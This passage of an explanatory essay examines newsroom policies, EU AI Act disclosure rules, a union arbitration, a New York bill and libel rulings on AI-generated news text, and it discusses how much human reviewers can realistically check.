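Other organisations bar AI from writing. AFP's chairman, Fabrice Fries, said in an interview that AI can assist the French news agency's journalism but cannot generate its content (Chen, 2026, *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*). Even when software identifies a video as a deepfake, a journalist makes the final judgment.

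The Financial Times code bans AI writing by default and allows it only in exceptional circumstances, under certain conditions and with approval. Crikey prohibits AI even for suggesting better phrasing, although Tobitt reports that the site had not sent its rules to the contributor whose articles it removed. The *AI Policy* of the entertainment site AV Club forbids AI authorship but lets writers use spelling and grammar checkers. The two are hard to separate because some grammar checkers now use language models and will rewrite a whole sentence.

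A ban on AI writing has the advantage of not depending on an editor's alertness at the end of a shift. But editors can't reliably tell whether a writer has obeyed it, and it doesn't prevent errors introduced during research. Berlingske barred AI from producing articles but still published invented quotations, which came from a summary used in research.

The Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, adopted a more graded system on 1 November 2026. According to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026), the newspaper divides AI use into support, organising and generation, and tells readers when generation plays a large part. It does not publish pictures or videos its reporters made with AI.

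### Whose opinion is it?

Readers of opinion pages may care more about whether a view is really the author's than about who chose the words. When the Wall Street Journal defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-assisted column, its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, proposed requiring that a column reflect the author's original argument and that the author have the standing and credibility to make it.

The Sydney Morning Herald reached the opposite decision in a similar case. Cath Ellis, a professor at Western Sydney University, had given Microsoft's Copilot 40,000 words of her own material and based early drafts of an opinion article on its output. Her university said the article reflected ideas she had developed over more than a decade. She would probably have passed Gigot's test, but the Herald removed the article because it does not let AI write stories for publication.

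Gigot's test seems reasonable for deciding whether an opinion is genuine, but it does not catch wrong figures. An author can sincerely believe a wrong figure, and a model can add one to an argument that is entirely the author's. The Journal's general policy covers this by requiring a journalist to review work that includes AI input before publication. A newspaper could sensibly accept a contributor's use of AI and still check every fact in the column.

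### How binding the codes are

Employers can enforce their own codes, but many professional codes are voluntary. The Society of Professional Journalists in the United States is revising its code for the first time in 12 years, chiefly because of AI. Nobody will be able to enforce the new version, as Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*.

Britain's main press regulator, IPSO, can act against its member publishers, but it judges what they print, not how they produce it. IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the Editors' Code applies whatever tools a journalist uses, and that the publisher is always responsible. The code requires editors to take care not to publish inaccurate information and to distinguish comment from fact. A summary of a meeting that presented the finance director's opinion of the pool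 as fact could therefore break the code, even if every word came from the meeting.

This approach has the advantage of treating human and AI errors alike, but it works only after someone complains, and many errors in local news never draw a complaint.

### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or altered by AI. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

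The law does not forbid publishers from relying fully on AI. A publisher may run political articles written by software without reviewing them, provided that it labels them. It has to review the articles only if it wants to omit the label.

#### What counts as review

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on these duties on 20 July. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, whether or not they pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public administration, health and justice. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, one of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision. A summary of the pool story on a newspaper's website would therefore need a label or a reviewer.

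According to PPC Land, a reviewer with relevant expertise must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval does not count as review. If an editor approves an article and AI then changes it, the publisher must treat it as AI-generated again.

The exception covers text only. If a newspaper clones the voices of its podcast presenters to discuss the news, it must tell listeners, even if an editor has approved every word. Ordinary colour correction of a photo does not usually have to be disclosed, but the Commission warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a news photo may mislead people.

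#### The code of practice

Publishers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in its final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signatories commit to keeping policies for human review or editorial control before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

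This means a careful newspaper doesn't have to build a second review system. But existing procedures failed at several newspapers that published AI errors. The Commission's guidelines depend on what actually happened to an article, which a written procedure doesn't show.

#### Enforcing the rule

Breaking the disclosure rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a local publisher with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

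To impose a fine, an authority would have to establish that AI produced the text and that nobody had properly reviewed it. Proving that AI produced it may become easier, because the Act also requires AI developers to add marks that software can detect. They had until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market. According to the code, such marks are less reliable in short texts. Proving that nobody properly reviewed the text will depend on the publisher's own records and on witnesses, because no mark can show whether an editor opened the council minutes.

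Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups on the code, doubts that the exception will work well. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, she points out that it is easy to end up with an almost finished article without opening the cited passages. Publishers that expect a label to put readers off also have a motive to overstate how much they review.

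Yu and colleagues make the broader criticism that formal editorial control can fall short of meaningful oversight, which requires the ability to inspect and influence the decisions that matter. An editor who checks every sentence may satisfy the rule without knowing which sources the software failed to find. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, comes closer to solving this problem by asking for editorial oversight of both AI output and the processes that produce it.

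### The Politico arbitration and New York's bill

A union contract can give journalists a way to force their employer to follow it, which a code usually doesn't. Politico's contract with its union required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would substantially affect members' jobs, and to have human oversight when AI assisted with newsgathering.

In 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It later offered subscribers Report Builder, a tool that writes policy reports from Politico's archive. The union challenged both, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract. The arbitrator rejected the company's argument that Report Builder was outside the newsroom.

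The decision interprets one contract and does not bind other publishers, but it matters because the arbitrator treated human oversight as an obligation rather than an aspiration. Journalists elsewhere would first have to negotiate a similar clause, which is difficult for freelancers and non-union staff.

In February 2026, New York state legislators introduced the NY FAIR News Act, which would extend such duties beyond individual contracts. As introduced, the bill required news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially produced and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. Publishers in the EU can choose to do only one of the two.

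American publishers would have a plausible constitutional objection to a law requiring them to review AI text. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised, partly because it interfered with editors' decisions. A duty to review differs in that it doesn't dictate what newspapers print, but a publisher could argue that the state has no right to tell them how to edit either.

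### Who answers for a libel

Libel law tests the argument from responsibility most directly, because a court must decide whether anyone owes the injured person a remedy. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court decided that no one did. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. The response included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim, found that it was wrong and did not publish it.

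In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's lawsuit. The court found that ChatGPT had warned users about errors and that Riehl had not taken the claim as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or any harm to himself.

A newspaper that printed such a claim would be in a much weaker position, because its readers would not have seen the chatbot's warnings and could reasonably take a news report as a statement of fact. The Georgia ruling therefore offers little protection to a publisher that prints AI output unread. The mistake seems to have done so little damage because Riehl checked the claim.

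In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible for what Grok posted from its own account. This was stricter than the Georgia decision, but the two do not simply contradict each other, because Grok's post was public and Riehl's conversation was private.

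Neither decision settles how American courts should treat a newspaper that publishes AI text without reading it. A public figure who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. If nobody at the newspaper read the article, nobody there knew what it said, but a court might well consider it reckless to publish accusations from software that is known to invent things. It would be strange if an outlet could reduce its liability by having no employee read its stories.

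### Responsibility without control

All these rules can put a reviewer in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a mistake the reviewer could not prevent. Elish took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots, although the design of the systems had contributed.

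Suppose a newsroom requires an editor to approve 160 AI-written items in an eight-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each. If checking an item's facts properly takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 and must approve the other 112 without a real review. If one of those libels somebody, the publisher can cite its policy of human approval and discipline her.

This objection is convincing against a rule that merely requires a name beside each article. Review can still be useful, since the editor may do excellent work on the 48 items she has time for. But the objection shows that the argument from responsibility applies to managers too. They decide how many items she receives, so they should answer for the 112 she could not check.

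#### Time and the power to refuse

The simplest remedy is to provide enough reviewers. In the invented example, the publisher would need four editors instead of one. That may cancel most of the savings from automation, which came from leaving out the checks.

The Indian news site Scroll caps the amount of AI-assisted output that staff have to review, according to the Reuters Institute. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, said that having to go through everything with a "fine-tooth comb" was causing fatigue. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, worried that the extra work fell on middle managers who were already fully occupied.

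Reviewers need the power to stop publication as well as enough time to review. The Washington Post released its AI podcast feature even though its testers had failed most of the scripts. A reviewer is much less likely to become a scapegoat if she can block an item and her managers must give a written reason to overrule her.

#### Records of the check

A newsroom can also log how each item reached publication. A useful log would record which sources the AI used, which of them the reviewer opened, how long she spent, what she changed, and whether any software altered the text afterwards. In the example, the log would show that she had three minutes per item, which would shift attention from her carelessness to her workload. It could also help a publisher prove to a European regulator that a review took place.

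A reviewer can open the minutes without reading them, and a manager can use the logged times to push her to work faster. A publisher should therefore recheck a sample of approved articles instead of treating a complete log as proof of accuracy.

Raghu has developed a more detailed kind of record called the News Atom. It labels the parts of a story sentence by sentence and records where each came from and who said it. IPTC, the standards body for news media, is exploring whether it could become a common standard. If the data included the finance director's name with her forecast about the pool, software could at least warn an editor when a summary left her name out.

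#### Checks before the editor, and across many stories

Automatic checks of quotations and figures can give the reviewer more time for judgment. If they reduced the work in the example from ten minutes an item to six, she could properly check 80 items a day instead of 48. But managers might treat a passed check as a reason to send her 160 items a day again.

Some faults are visible only across many articles. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of translations that use male pronouns too often, a pattern that someone analysing 10,000 translations can detect but an editor reading one can't. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, also wants people to look for patterns across AI output as well as check single cases. This is a useful additional check, but it comes too late for someone already harmed by a false article.

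#### Publishing less

The last option is to publish only as much as the staff can review. The editor in the example can properly check 48 items a day, so she could approve that many and drop the rest. Readers would miss some news, which is a real loss in a town with no other paper. The publisher could reduce that loss by giving her the items that accuse people or report disputed claims, and running weather and sports results automatically, with a label where the law requires one. She would then be responsible only for the stories she had time to check, and the publisher would be openly responsible for the others.
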